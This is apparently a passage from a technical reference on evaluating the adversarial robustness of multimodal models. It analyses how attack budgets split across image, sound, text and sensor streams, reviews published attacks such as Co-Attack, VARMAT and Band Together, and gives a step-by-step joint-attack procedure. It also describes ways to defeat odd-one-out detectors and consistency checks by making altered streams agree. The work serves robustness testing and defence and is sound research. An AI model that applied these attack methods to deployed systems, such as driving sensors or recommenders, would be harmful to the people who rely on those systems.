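The gaps between cells are less of a problem. A larger budget includes every attack available under a smaller one, so the true accuracy at 1.5 units and 0.2 metres must lie between the true values at 1 unit and 0.15 metres and at 2 units and 0.3 metres. If that range is too wide to separate the models, the evaluator can add cells. However, the number of cells grows quickly with the number of streams. With five levels per stream, two streams need 25 cells and three need 125.

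An evaluator can't use a grid to decide whether text or sound is "weaker" without a way to convert one budget into the other, but can use it to measure how much change to one input lowers accuracy as much as a given change to the other. For the film reviews, an evaluator could raise the sound budget until accuracy falls to 39.50%, the score after a one-word change to the text. If the recording is then unintelligible, it is reasonable on most scales to call text the weaker input. If a faint hiss is enough, the original ranking resulted mainly from the choice of budgets.

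## What changes when one budget is divided among the inputs?

Once an evaluator has set an exchange rate between streams, a budget-split adversary can trade change in one stream for change in another. It is never weaker than the single-source adversary, because it can still put the whole budget into one stream. Whether it is stronger depends on the model. If the model responds roughly linearly to small changes, dividing the budget gives the attacker no advantage. But if the model combines streams by voting, or discards a stream that disagrees with the rest, dividing the budget can make an attack succeed where a single-source attack would fail.

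### The linear case

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) shows that, to a first approximation, the best attack of size ε raises the loss by ε times the dual norm of the loss gradient. Which norm this is depends on how the attack's size is limited. If the attacker may change every input value by up to ε, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, because the attacker shifts each value by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Under an ℓ2 limit, it is the gradient's ℓ2 norm.

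The following comparison of attackers is this reference's own derivation from that result. For each stream, let

g_i = ε_i × (dual norm of the loss gradient for stream i)

This is roughly how much the loss rises if the attacker spends the whole budget on stream i. If the attacker uses only a fraction s_i of stream i's budget, the rise is s_i·g_i, so an attack on several streams gains

s_1·g_1 + … + s_k·g_k

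The attackers differ only in the fractions they may choose:

- The single-source adversary sets one fraction to 1 and the rest to 0, and gains the largest g_i.
- The budget-split adversary chooses fractions that sum to at most one. If they sum to exactly one, the gain is a weighted average of the g_i, which can't exceed the largest of them. The best choice is to spend everything on that stream.
- The all-source adversary sets every fraction to 1 and gains the sum of the g_i.

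Some studies instead use a shared ℓ2 budget, which requires the squares of the fractions to sum to at most one. The best attack then makes each fraction proportional to g_i and gains √(g_1² + … + g_k²). An equal split sets every fraction to 1/k and gains the average of the g_i.

The table shows the gains for three models whose g_i add up to 6:

| Attack | g = (3, 2, 1) | g = (2, 2, 2) | g = (5, 0.5, 0.5) |
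|---|---|---|---|
| Single-source | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Budget-split | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Shared ℓ2 budget | 3.74 | 3.46 | 5.05 |
| All-source | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Equal split | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In this approximation, an equal split gains exactly 1/k of what the all-source attack gains, and it never beats any other attack in the table.

The exchange rate still matters, because each g_i contains ε_i. If the evaluator doubles the budget for the second stream, (3, 2, 1) becomes (3, 4, 1), and the second stream becomes the best target.

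Single-source and budget-split attacks are equally strong against a linear classifier. Suppose an attacker uses 30% of the camera budget and 70% of the LiDAR budget. The combined perturbation is a weighted average of two single-source attacks, one that uses the full camera budget (weight 0.3) and one that uses the full LiDAR budget (weight 0.7). The set of all such averages, called the convex hull of the single-source set, is exactly the budget-split set. A linear classifier's boundary is flat, so if it misses both sets of single-source perturbations, it also misses every average of their members. *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (2019) uses the same convex-hull geometry for two kinds of noise in one input.

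The argument also works for a nonlinear model if the inputs it gets right form a convex set, meaning that a straight line between any two of them never leaves the set. If such a model survives every single-source attack on an example, it also survives every budget-split attack.

Deep networks have no such guarantee. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (2021) relies on a similar argument for training and calls it "at least plausible" for ReLU networks, which are piecewise linear. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues warn that curvature may dominate for perturbations of realistic size, although the linear term dominated in their image experiments.

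### A shared ℓ2 budget

Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference*, derive a guarantee for two streams under one ℓ2 budget. Their model concatenates the features and applies a linear classifier. For each stream they define a vulnerability indicator η_i, which multiplies the weight the classifier gives the stream by how fast the stream's evidence can change when its input changes. If the correct answer leads its nearest rival by a margin m, no attack smaller than the following sizes can succeed:

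both streams altered: m / √(η_1² + η_2²)

only stream 1 altered: m / η_1

Giving the attacker access to the second stream shrinks the guaranteed size by about 5% when the indicators are 3 and 1, and by 29% when they are equal. The guaranteed sizes are lower bounds, so the smallest successful attack may be larger.

Some experiments suggest that one stream often dominates. On Kinetics-Sounds, an ordinary fusion model had 64.3% accuracy without an attack, 61.6% when PGD altered the video and 11.0% when it altered the sound. Accuracy was 26.8% when both streams were attacked, higher than under the audio attack, but the joint attack had an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 and the single-stream attacks had 1.0, so the result doesn't mean that access to both streams weakened the attacker.

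### Where dividing the budget helps

Splitting the budget can raise a wrong answer's score more than a single-source attack does when the model has a gate, where one stream controls how much another counts. Suppose a model scores a wrong answer by multiplying the video evidence for it by a gate computed from the sound, and both numbers start at 1. Spending the full budget on either stream raises its number to 2, so the score becomes 2. Spending half on each raises both numbers to 1.5, so the score becomes 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25.

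The same gate can also make splitting the budget less effective. Suppose the attacker wants to suppress the right answer, and the full budget can lower either number from 1 to 0. A single-source attack then brings the product to 0, but an even split lowers each number to 0.5 and the product only to 0.25. An evaluator therefore has to test whether a model with gates is more vulnerable to a divided budget.

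Splitting also helps the attacker when the first part of a budget does a disproportionately large share of the damage. Tramèr and Boneh's tests of two types of change to one image include a case where half a rotation budget still lets the attacker move an important feature, and the attacker can use the other half for noise. The convex-hull argument doesn't cover rotations, because the average of an image and its rotated copy is a double exposure, not an image rotated half as far.

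They trained each model on the more harmful of two types of change for each image. These are the accuracies on 1,000 test images, in per cent:

| Images and types of change | One type per image | Divided budget |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, two kinds of noise | 61.1 | 58.0 |
| CIFAR-10, noise and rotation or shifting | 65.7 | 56.0 |
| Handwritten digits, noise and rotation or shifting | 83.8 | 62.6 |

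Tramèr and Boneh read the first row as agreeing with the linear prediction that splitting doesn't help. The small drop of about 31 images could come from curvature in the network or from a better search by the mixed attack. The larger drops show that a model trained against each type of change separately can still be weak against a mixture, but they don't measure how often this happens with separate input streams.

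### A mean and a median

This example, also constructed for this reference, shows how much the fusion method can matter. Three streams each produce a score of +1, and the model answers correctly if the combined score is positive. The attacker can lower the scores by a total of 2.4, divided among the streams in any way.

| How the attacker divides the shift | Scores | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
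| No attack | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.4 on one score | −1.4, 1, 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 1.2 on each of two | −0.2, −0.2, 1 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| 0.8 on each of three | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The mean depends only on the total shift, so it stays at 0.2 however the attacker divides that total. An attacker can't defeat the median by shifting one score, however far, but can by shifting two scores by 1.2 each. An evaluator who tested only single-source attacks and an equal three-way split would find no successful attack on the median.

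With three scores of +1, the attacker must lower two of them by more than 1 each to defeat the median, so the total reduction must exceed 2. To defeat the mean, the total reduction must exceed 3. With five scores of +1, it must exceed 3 for the median and 5 for the mean.

Whether the mean or the median is safer depends on whether the attacker can change one stream by a large amount or several streams by smaller amounts. An attacker who could shift one score by 4 would defeat the mean, while the median would still be correct.

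The mean of the three scores is positive on one side of a plane, so the set of scores it classifies correctly is convex. The median is positive when at least two scores are positive, and this set isn't convex. For example, (−1.4, 1, 1) and (1, −1.4, 1) both have a positive median, but their average, (−0.2, −0.2, 1), has a median of −0.2.

### Defences that look for one bad stream

Many defences remove a stream that disagrees with the rest before combining them. Suppose the mean-fusion model above first drops the score farthest from the median if it is more than 1.5 away, and the attacker can now shift the scores by a total of 3.6. Without this rule, the mean would be −0.2 however the attacker divided the shift, so the attack would succeed.

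With the added rule, no attack on one score works. A shift of more than 1.5 makes the model drop the altered score, and a smaller one leaves the mean at 0.5 or higher. But if the attacker lowers two scores by 1.8 each, the three scores become −0.8, −0.8 and 1. The median is −0.8, so the model drops the clean score and answers wrongly using the two altered scores, which agree fully. Lowering all three by 1.2 also works, because the scores stay equal and the model drops nothing.

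The odd-one-out defence of Yang, Lin and colleagues is a trained network, so it may not behave like this simple rule. An evaluator could test this by making the altered streams agree while keeping the change in each one small, because both steps remove the evidence that such a defence relies on.

Two recent papers on vehicles cover parts of this problem. When two sensors disagree, *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) suggests checking which one doesn't match how the scene should have changed since the last moment. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) states that its consistency check assumes an attacker can't falsify both a vehicle's radio messages and the sensor readings that would contradict them. If the attacker can falsify both, the paper recommends either hardware that verifies the sensor data or additional sensors that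 the same attack can't reach.

In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan (2026) altered recorded sensor data to imitate the effects of physical spoofing. The simulated attack adds a false camera detection and a matching cluster of LiDAR points, and Khan reports that this agreement between the sensors can compromise fusion. The result supports the concern about agreement but doesn't show whether a fixed budget would cover both changes.

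### VARMAT and the reallocated attack

Zhang and colleagues ran a more direct test of how to divide a budget among streams in their November 2025 paper on VARMAT, short for Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training. VARMAT itself is a training method, but the paper also introduces an attack that gives more of the budget to streams that look vulnerable. For each example, it works as follows:

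1. Run the model and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each stream's features.
2. Multiply the size of each stream's gradient by the size of its features.
3. Divide each product by the sum of the products, giving values v_m that sum to one.
4. Smooth these values with a softmax, so that each stream's weight w_m is proportional to e^(v_m/T). The temperature T controls the smoothing, and the main experiments use 0.5.
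5. Run FGSM or PGD with a limit of w_m·λ·‖x_m‖ on stream m, where λ is the overall strength and ‖x_m‖ is the size of that stream's features.

The product in step 2 is proportional to g_i, because the budget is a fixed fraction of the feature norm and the attack uses a Euclidean norm, which is its own dual. Step 2 therefore estimates the damage from applying the whole budget to each stream alone.

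The team tested HighMMT on three datasets. CMU-MOSEI (sentiment) and UR-FUNNY (humour) contain text, audio and video, and AVMNIST contains images and audio. They compared four kinds of fast adversarial training, which saves time by using a one-step attack. FGSM-RS starts each attack from a random perturbation, while FGSM-EP, FGSM-MEP and FGSM-PCO reuse information from earlier rounds.

The table gives robust accuracy at λ = 0.5 for models trained without VARMAT. Standard PGD here appears to split the budget equally among the streams, as the paper's training algorithm does.

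| Training | CMU-MOSEI, standard | CMU-MOSEI, reallocated | UR-FUNNY, standard | UR-FUNNY, reallocated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 55.76 | 55.12 | 40.45 | 38.19 |
| FGSM-EP | 63.77 | 58.86 | 49.43 | 47.73 |
| FGSM-MEP | 63.79 | 58.65 | 46.50 | 44.52 |
| FGSM-PCO | 61.73 | 53.63 | 41.21 | 35.82 |

Reallocation lowered every score by 0.64 to 8.10 points. It also reversed a ranking on CMU-MOSEI, where FGSM-PCO scored about six points above FGSM-RS under the standard attack but 1.5 points below it under the reallocated one. On AVMNIST, standard PGD had already left all four models below 2%, so the reallocated attack could lower their scores only slightly further.

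In some cases, how the budget was divided mattered more than the number of attack steps. The FGSM-PCO model scored 61.73% on CMU-MOSEI under ten steps of standard PGD, but only 56.26% under one step with a reallocated budget. The one-step reallocated attack was also stronger than standard PGD against FGSM-EP and FGSM-MEP, but not against FGSM-RS.

Zhang and colleagues don't explain why reallocation made so little difference to the FGSM-RS model. Its streams may be about equally vulnerable, so that moving the budget gains little. Alternatively, the gradient on clean features may be a poor guide to the best division.

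### Why this isn't the strongest split

The softmax spreads the budget more evenly than the attack's own estimate recommends. If g = (3, 2, 1), step 3 gives the values 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17, and the softmax at T = 0.5 turns them into weights of about 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23. In the linear approximation, the resulting attacks compare as follows:

| Division of the budget | Gain |
|---|---|
| Equal shares | 2.00 |
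| Softmax, T = 0.5 | 2.22 |
| Values from step 3, without the softmax | 2.33 |
| Softmax, T = 0.1 | 2.79 |
| Everything on the most vulnerable stream | 3.00 |

The setting used in the main experiments achieves only about a fifth of the possible improvement over equal shares, and the attack would have been stronger without the softmax. The measured drops therefore show that testing with equal shares can overstate robustness, but not by how much.

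Putting the whole budget on one stream wouldn't always be best either, because a real model may behave like the median of its streams' scores. Suppose three streams have scores of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. Only the middle score affects the median at first, so the other two have a gradient of zero. With T = 0.5, the attack puts 79% of the budget on the middle score and 11% on each of the others. If the total shift is 2.4, the scores become about 0.64, −0.89 and 0.84, and the median is still positive. Lowering the first two scores by 1.2 each would have made it negative. The gradient at the clean input doesn't show this, because the lowest score affects the median only after the middle score has fallen below it.

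The size of the attack also casts doubt on the estimate, which comes from a linear approximation that is reliable only for small changes. At λ = 0.5, an equal three-way split can change each stream's features by about 17% of their norm.

Because the attack acts on extracted features, it may also favour a stream whose features no small change to the real input would disturb.

### Training with the VARMAT penalty

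VARMAT doesn't train on the reallocated attack. It trains on an ordinary attack with equal shares and adds a penalty to the loss:

penalty = β × (‖gradient for stream 1‖ + … + ‖gradient for stream M‖)

When a stream has a smaller gradient, a small change in it raises the loss less. Streams with large gradients contribute most to the penalty, so training concentrates on them without an explicit rule for dividing the budget. The team set β to 1,000 for CMU-MOSEI and 50 for the other datasets, based on the size of the gradients in an undefended model.

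The table gives accuracy under the reallocated PGD attack at λ = 0.5, without and then with the penalty:

| Training | CMU-MOSEI | UR-FUNNY | AVMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 55.12 / 64.91 | 38.19 / 53.97 | 0.33 / 0.80 |
| FGSM-EP | 58.86 / 65.00 | 47.73 / 54.54 | 0.06 / 8.53 |
| FGSM-MEP | 58.65 / 64.20 | 44.52 / 52.36 | 0.22 / 2.63 |
| FGSM-PCO | 53.63 / 58.15 | 35.82 / 58.03 | 0.37 / 0.84 |

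On CMU-MOSEI and UR-FUNNY, the penalty raised accuracy by 4.5 to 22.2 points, and clean accuracy changed by less than two points. The results were much weaker on AVMNIST, where FGSM-EP gained about 8.5 points but lost 5.6 points of clean accuracy, and every model still failed on more than 90% of examples.

The paper's headline gains of 12.73, 22.21 and 11.19 points are the largest for each dataset across the training methods and attacks. All models were trained at λ = 0.01, a fiftieth of the strength used in these tests. The reported comparisons don't include a baseline trained at a higher strength, so simply training against stronger attacks might provide some of the benefit.

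Zhang and colleagues compared the penalty with several alternatives on CMU-MOSEI, using standard PGD at λ = 0.5:

| Training strategy | FGSM-RS | FGSM-EP | FGSM-MEP | FGSM-PCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 55.76 | 63.77 | 63.79 | 61.73 |
| Penalise every stream (VARMAT) | 68.49 | 68.58 | 67.46 | 65.58 |
| Penalise only the most vulnerable stream | 62.63 | 66.79 | 65.15 | 63.45 |
| Attack only the most vulnerable stream | 51.88 | 59.96 | 62.76 | 64.98 |
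| Train on the reallocated attack | 35.54 | 17.51 | 52.14 | 26.60 |
| Penalise gradient norm × feature norm | 75.83 | 74.52 | 74.31 | 72.80 |

Training directly on the reallocated attack did worse than ordinary training in every case. The team expected poor results because three of the training methods reuse old perturbations, which no longer fit when the budget moves between streams. Reuse can't be the whole explanation, since FGSM-RS, by the team's description, doesn't reuse perturbations and still lost 20 points.

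The team warns that the best results in the table, which come from penalising the product of the two norms, are misleading. The model can reduce the product by shrinking its features towards zero, which also shrinks a budget defined as a fraction of the feature norm. When the team attacked the raw inputs at λ = 0.1, the accuracies of these models fell to between 2.76% and 29.51%, while the VARMAT models kept 9.58% with FGSM-RS and between 39.33% and 53.67% with the other methods.

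This check is valuable because it exposes a defence that looked good only under a feature budget. But it includes no models trained without a penalty, so it can't establish that VARMAT improves robustness to attacks on the inputs. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that some of these attacks exceeded the natural range of the inputs.

Penalising the gradient alone has a similar loophole in the other direction. If a model scales up its features and the next layer undoes the change, the gradients shrink but the model is no more robust, because the budget grows with the features. The gains in the tables suggest that training did more than rescale the features, but a lower penalty isn't by itself evidence of a more robust model.

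### Other ways to optimise the division

Searches found no attack that looks for the best division of one budget among input streams by trying both spending it all on one stream and spreading it over several. The closest recent work, *Don't Waste the Noise* (Shirian and Vadaei, 2026), divides a budget within a single image. It limits the average change across all pixel values to 4/255 and also caps the change at each location, at about 12/255 on average.

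Under a linear model, dividing the budget can be worthwhile if a cap prevents the attacker from concentrating it all on one stream. Suppose g = (3, 2, 1) and no stream may use more than half the shared budget. The attacker should then put half on the most vulnerable stream and half on the next, for a gain of 2.5.

Shirian and Vadaei compute the gradient once on the clean image and use it to rank locations by importance. During the attack, they reward changes at locations of above-average importance and penalise changes elsewhere. The total budget and the caps stay the same. Across ten combinations of model and dataset, their attack's success rate was 2.52 to 17.70 percentage points higher than that of the best of three comparable attacks.

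The comparison attacks placed 10.6% to 11.3% of their total change in the most important tenth of locations, close to an even spread. The new attack placed 19.2% to 30.4% there. But in separate tests, a specialised attack for this type of budget, adapted from earlier work, was stronger than the new one. As with VARMAT, an attack can beat an even spread without finding the best division.

The attack in *Band Together* promotes an item to many users at once. It coordinates the direction of changes to the image and text instead of dividing a budget between them. The researchers found that different users dominate the image gradient and the text gradient, so the two changes can target different audiences and weaken the overall attack. They added a term that favours image and text gradients pointing the same way.

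When an attack targets many users, a gain in average loss may also be the wrong target. Suppose one user responds only to the image and another only to the text. Spending the full budget on either stream raises that user's score for the item by 3, and spending half raises it by 1.5. If the item needs a rise of 2 to appear in a user's recommendations, a single-source attack reaches one user and an even split reaches neither. If it needs a rise of only 1, the even split reaches both. The average score rises by 1.5 in all of these cases.

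## How should an attack on several inputs be run and reported?

If a joint attack does less damage than one of its single-source parts on the same examples and with the same budgets, the evaluator has optimised the joint attack badly, because the all-source adversary could have copied the single-source attack.

Published results sometimes fail this test. Zhang, Yi and Sang (2022), in *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, attacked ALBEF and TCL, two models that combine an image with a sentence. The task was visual entailment, in which the model decides whether the picture supports the sentence. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 2/255 and replace one word. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, in per cent:

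| Attack | ALBEF | TCL |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 77.30 | 72.47 |
| Image and text, computed separately | 70.57 | 66.46 |
| Image and text, coordinated (Co-Attack) | 79.27 | 76.43 |

Adding a separately computed word change weakened the image attack by 6 to 7 points. Co-Attack, the team's own method, beat this combination by 9 to 10 points but beat the image-only attack by only 2 to 4. The smaller difference is the better estimate of how much this attacker gained from access to the text.

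An evaluator can make any joint attack pass the test by saving the results of the single-stream attacks and counting an example as broken if either the joint attack or a single-stream attack broke it. Passing this way doesn't show that the joint search works well, since a search that found nothing new would also pass. It therefore helps to report how many examples only the joint attack broke.

### Why separate attacks can cancel out

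Suppose a picture shows a dog and the sentence is "A dog is running". An image attack that makes the model detect a cat breaks the match, and so does replacing "dog" with "cat" in the sentence. If the attacker does both, the picture and sentence match again and the model gives its original answer, because each change works only when the other input is clean.

Zhang and colleagues describe the problem geometrically. Each attack shifts the model's joint embedding, the list of numbers that summarises image and sentence together. If the two shifts simply add, and have lengths a and b with an angle β between them, the combined shift has length

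√(a² + b² + 2ab·cos β)

If two attacks each shift the embedding by a length of 1, the combined shift has a length of 1.73 when the angle between them is 60 degrees, 1 at 120 degrees and 0.52 at 150 degrees. Beyond 120 degrees, the two attacks together move the embedding less than either does alone. When the attacks were computed separately, the team found angles across the whole range from 0 to 180 degrees.

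Co-Attack reduces these conflicts by attacking the text first and then the image. While the image is still clean, it makes the word replacement that shifts the joint embedding furthest. It then runs PGD on the image, paired with the altered sentence, to push the embedding away from both its position before the image attack and its position for the original pair. The text comes first because a search over words is harder to steer than a search over pixel values. With this method, most of the angles fell below 90 degrees.

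Coordination didn't always help. When ALBEF had to find the right caption for pictures from the MSCOCO dataset, the separate attacks succeeded 60.54% of the time and Co-Attack 58.84%. On Flickr30K, another captioned-photo dataset, an image-only attack with a different optimiser reached 70.20%, almost the same as Co-Attack's 70.60%. Adding that optimiser to Co-Attack lowered its success on ALBEF's visual entailment from 79.27% to 76.33%, below the plain image-only attack. An evaluator therefore has reason to run several optimisers and keep the most damaging result for each example.

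*Band Together* (May 2026) attributes the conflict to different users dominating the image and text gradients. The researchers attacked two recommenders, VBPR and MMGCN, to try to get unpopular products into users' top 50 recommendations, using Amazon data for baby products, sports goods and clothing. For each product, they identified the group of users who contributed most to the image gradient and the group who contributed most to the text gradient. The average share of these users who were in both groups ranged from 0.262 to 0.575 across the six combinations of model and dataset.

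*Band Together* treats these groups as largely distinct. But the two groups are the same size, so an overlap of 0.262 means they share about 42% of their members, and 0.575 means about 73%. This shared membership conflicts with the paper's description more clearly in some settings than in others.

Adding a term to align the two gradients barely strengthened the attack. For VBPR on baby products, ordinary PGD on both embeddings raised the average share of users who saw the product from 0.667% to 4.111% (a relative gain of 516.15%). With the alignment term, the share reached 4.143% (520.99%). Either the mismatch between the gradients barely weakens the attack, or aligning them is a weak remedy. The researchers' other results support the second explanation, because the gains were much larger when the attack targeted only the users who dominate one stream's gradient. That approach is computationally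 demanding because it requires a separate gradient for every user.

The alignment term made more difference when the researchers used it to generate training attacks. For VBPR on clothing, the aligned PGD attack produced a gain of 898.38% against a model trained without the term and 27.70% against one trained with it. This was the largest improvement among the six combinations, but the attack raised the underlying shares of users to only 0.312% and 0.038%, respectively.

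### A procedure for the joint attack

The following procedure is for an all-source adversary who knows the whole model:

1. Attack each stream alone from several random starts, and save the most damaging perturbation for each example.
2. Start the joint attack from the best single-source perturbation, with the other streams clean. Run it again from random points inside all the budgets.
3. At each step, compute the gradient of one shared loss for every continuous stream, using the inputs as altered so far. Move each stream by a step proportional to its own budget, then clip it to that budget.
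4. If one stream is text, alternate. After updating the continuous streams, try replacement words against the altered inputs and keep the most damaging one.
5. Repeat the attack with losses that also target any gate or detector in the model.
6. Add steps and restarts until they stop lowering accuracy.
7. Run attacks that don't use the model's gradients.
8. For each example, keep the worst result from any of these attacks, including the single-source ones.

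To cover a budget-split adversary, the evaluator can fix one division of the budget, run the same procedure with the reduced limits, and repeat for other divisions.

A joint search that starts from a single-source solution begins with at least the damage that solution causes. *VLATTACK* (2023) has a similar structure, attacking single streams and also searching across combinations of image and text perturbations. In tests on five vision-language models and six tasks, it was stronger than both single-stream attacks and earlier multimodal attacks.

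Each input needs its own step size because the budgets can differ greatly in numerical size. An attack that starts at one edge of its allowed range has to travel 2ε to reach the other, so with ten steps, each step should be at least ε/5. For the car detector, with budgets of 2 units of colour and 0.3 metres, the minimum steps are 0.4 units and 0.06 metres. If the evaluator used 0.06 for both, the camera values could move by only 0.6 units in ten steps, less than a third of their budget, and the joint attack would be mostly a LiDAR attack.

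The problem would be worse with the budgets in *Push-Pull*, where the visual limit is 1,000 times the audio limit. Ten steps sized for audio would use at most 0.2% of the visual budget. The attacks in *Band Together* avoid this by taking ten steps of 1.25·ε/10 in each stream, which makes the step size proportional to that stream's budget. Together, the ten steps can reach the limit from a clean input, but they can't cross the whole range from −ε to +ε.

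### Alternating between images and words

Co-Attack chooses its replacement word before the image changes and keeps it throughout. DeBias-Attack, described in June 2026 by Yu, Cao and colleagues in *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction*, selects the word again after every image update. It picks one word position at the start and gets candidate replacements from a language model. After each update, it keeps the candidate that most reduces the match between sentence and image, counting both the original image and the current altered one. The attack runs for eight rounds with an image budget of 8/255.

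The team tested how well attacks transfer by computing each attack on one model and applying it to others without querying them. On Flickr30K, the team's attacks computed on ALBEF made a version of CLIP, a model that encodes images and text separately, pick the wrong caption 70.06% of the time, compared with 30.03% for Co-Attack.

The alternating updates don't explain all of this difference, and the reported experiments don't isolate their effect. DeBias-Attack also removes part of the gradient that seems specific to the model used to compute the attack, and its success rate was 56.93% without that correction. The strongest earlier attack in the comparison, GLEAM, reached 66.92%, so the advance over recent work is much smaller than over Co-Attack. Differences of a few points also need caution because the paper reports both 97.68% and 91.89% for what appears to be the same transfer from ALBEF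 to TCL.

The same comparison contains more failures of the opening test. In 10 of the 24 transfer results for Flickr30K, Co-Attack did less damage than BERT-Attack, which only replaces a word. When the attacks were transferred from CLIP to ALBEF, for example, Co-Attack succeeded 8.92% of the time and BERT-Attack 9.83%. One plausible reason is that an image perturbation tuned to one model can weaken the effect of the word change on another. An evaluator who reports transfer attacks should also test each altered input alone on the target model.

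### Which loss should the attack raise?

The obvious loss measures how wrong the final answer is, but PGD may find stronger attacks with a different one. TalkNet, the speaker-detection model attacked in *Push-Pull*, has three outputs during training: one from the combined streams, one from audio and one from video. It uses only the combined output for its answer. Chen and colleagues nevertheless did more damage by attacking all three, with the loss

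L = L_combined + 0.4·L_audio + 0.4·L_video

than by attacking the combined output alone. The extra outputs have no influence on the answer, so the narrower attack must have missed perturbations that were available to it. An evaluator should try several losses and judge each by its effect on the final answer.

If a model has a detector that looks for altered streams, the evaluator can add a term for it:

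L = L_answer + c·L_detector

For the odd-one-out defence of Yang, Lin and colleagues, L_detector could reward the attack when the detector reports that no stream is altered. If the attacker alters two of the three streams, L_detector could instead reward the attack when the detector identifies the clean stream as the altered one. The weight c should be swept, because with a large value the attack may use its whole budget to fool the detector without changing the answer. An attack on a gate similarly adds a term that raises the influence of an altered stream.

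### Checking for hidden gradients

A defence can make gradients useless without making the model robust. For instance, if a model rounds its inputs to coarse steps, a tiny change usually doesn't affect the output. The gradient is then zero almost everywhere, so PGD has no direction to follow, although larger changes may still cause mistakes.

An evaluator can expose a failure of white-box PGD with a transfer attack, computed on a similar model without the defence, or with a query-based attack, which tries many changes and keeps those that make the output worse. PGD has failed if either attack does more damage with the same budgets. Query-based attacks on several streams can be slow. *HQA-VLAttack*, which studies attackers who can see only a model's predictions, criticises methods that search back and forth between image and text for using many queries.

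Such checks would be valuable for the defence in *Push-Pull*. Chen and colleagues added terms to TalkNet's training loss that group speech features together and separate them from non-speech features. With the best pair of terms, mean average precision under joint PGD rose from 47.79% to 93.15%. Adding adversarial training raised it as high as 99.97%.

These gains may be real, but the team tested the defended models at only one budget, using only PGD and two closely related attacks, all of which follow the model's gradients. The results are also erratic, with two of the terms giving 80.98% and 88.93% separately but 64.11% together. Raising the budget would be a simple further check. A large enough perturbation can replace the input entirely, so accuracy should eventually collapse. If it doesn't, the attack is probably broken.

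### Designing the attack after seeing the defence

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) sets out the general standard for such tests. The evaluator should assume the attacker knows how the defence works and design an adaptive attack against its mechanism. The paper also recommends basic checks, such as whether the attack gets stronger with more steps and a larger budget.

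*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) got past a series of published defences even though their developers had already tried adaptive attacks, and found no single attack that would have worked for all of them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) restates the standard for language models, arguing that passing a fixed list of known attacks is weak evidence of robustness because a real attacker can study the defence first and adjust.

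Running PGD on every stream of a multimodal model isn't necessarily an adaptive attack. The attacker may also need to make the altered streams agree to get past a consistency check. If the defence gives less weight to noisy streams, the changes may also need to not look like noise.

### Counting an example only if it survives every attack

The procedure produces many results for each example, and per-example worst-case accuracy combines them. An example counts as correct only if the model gets it right under every attack the evaluator ran. For n examples and a set of attacks A,

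worst-case accuracy = (1/n) × the sum over examples of min over a in A of c_a

where c_a is 1 if the model is right under attack a and 0 if it is wrong.

Suppose three attacks each break a different 30% of the examples. Accuracy is 70% under each attack and on average, but only 10% of the examples survive all three. If the attacks had all broken the same 30%, the worst-case accuracy would be 70%.

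This measure suits an attacker who can choose a different attack for each input and find out which one works. An attacker who must commit to one method will usually do less damage, so the scores for individual attacks are still worth reporting. Each additional attack can lower the worst-case figure but not raise it, so a comparison between two models is fair only if the evaluator has attacked both equally hard.

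If a model's outputs vary randomly between runs, the evaluation needs a control. A model that makes a random mistake on 5% of runs, even on clean inputs, will make at least one mistake in ten runs about 40% of the time. Testing it against ten attacks and keeping the worst result would therefore make useless attacks look effective. The evaluator can measure this effect by running the clean input ten times and again keeping the worst result.

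Average precision is a score for a whole test set, so individual scenes aren't marked right or wrong. To combine several attacks, an evaluator can keep the one with the highest loss on each scene and calculate average precision over the resulting set. This only approximates the worst case, because the attacks with the highest loss don't always produce the lowest average precision.

Evaluators should also test their rule for success on clean inputs. Yu and colleagues asked chatbots to describe attacked images, and counted an attack as successful when the description matched the image less closely than the average description of a clean image did. If clean scores are spread evenly around their average, half of the clean descriptions would also count as successes. The reported success rate of 67.46% for GPT-4o, an older model, is hard to interpret without the rate for clean images.

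### A reporting table for three streams

An attacker could alter three streams in seven possible combinations. The table shows how an evaluator might report them, using invented figures for a model that combines images, sound and text. All figures are accuracies in per cent, and clean accuracy is 90%. In the budget columns, each stream has the same fraction of its full limit, while a budget grid would also cover uneven combinations. The oracle never receives the attacked streams.

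| Attacked streams | Quarter budget | Half budget | Full budget | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 82 | 70 | 48 | 84 |
| Sound | 88 | 84 | 76 | 87 |
| Text | 80 | 68 | 52 | 80 |
| Image and sound | 79 | 61 | 33 | 72 |
| Image and text | 70 | 44 | 15 | 58 |
| Sound and text | 77 | 60 | 36 | 76 |
| All three (all-source) | 65 | 36 | 8 | – |
| Any one, chosen for each example (single-source) | 74 | 52 | 27 | – |
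| One budget, divided in any way (budget-split) | 73 | 50 | 24 | – |
| Image-only model, image attacked | 58 | 35 | 10 | – |
| Sound-only model, sound attacked | 53 | 46 | 34 | – |
| Text-only model, text attacked | 60 | 42 | 21 | – |

Each figure is a per-example worst case, so an example that fails when the attacker alters only the image also counts as a failure at every larger budget and in every row where the attacker may alter the image and something else. The evaluator can therefore save computation by skipping any example that a smaller attack has already broken. Without skipping, ten starts of 100 steps for each of seven combinations and three budgets require 21,000 gradient calculations per example.

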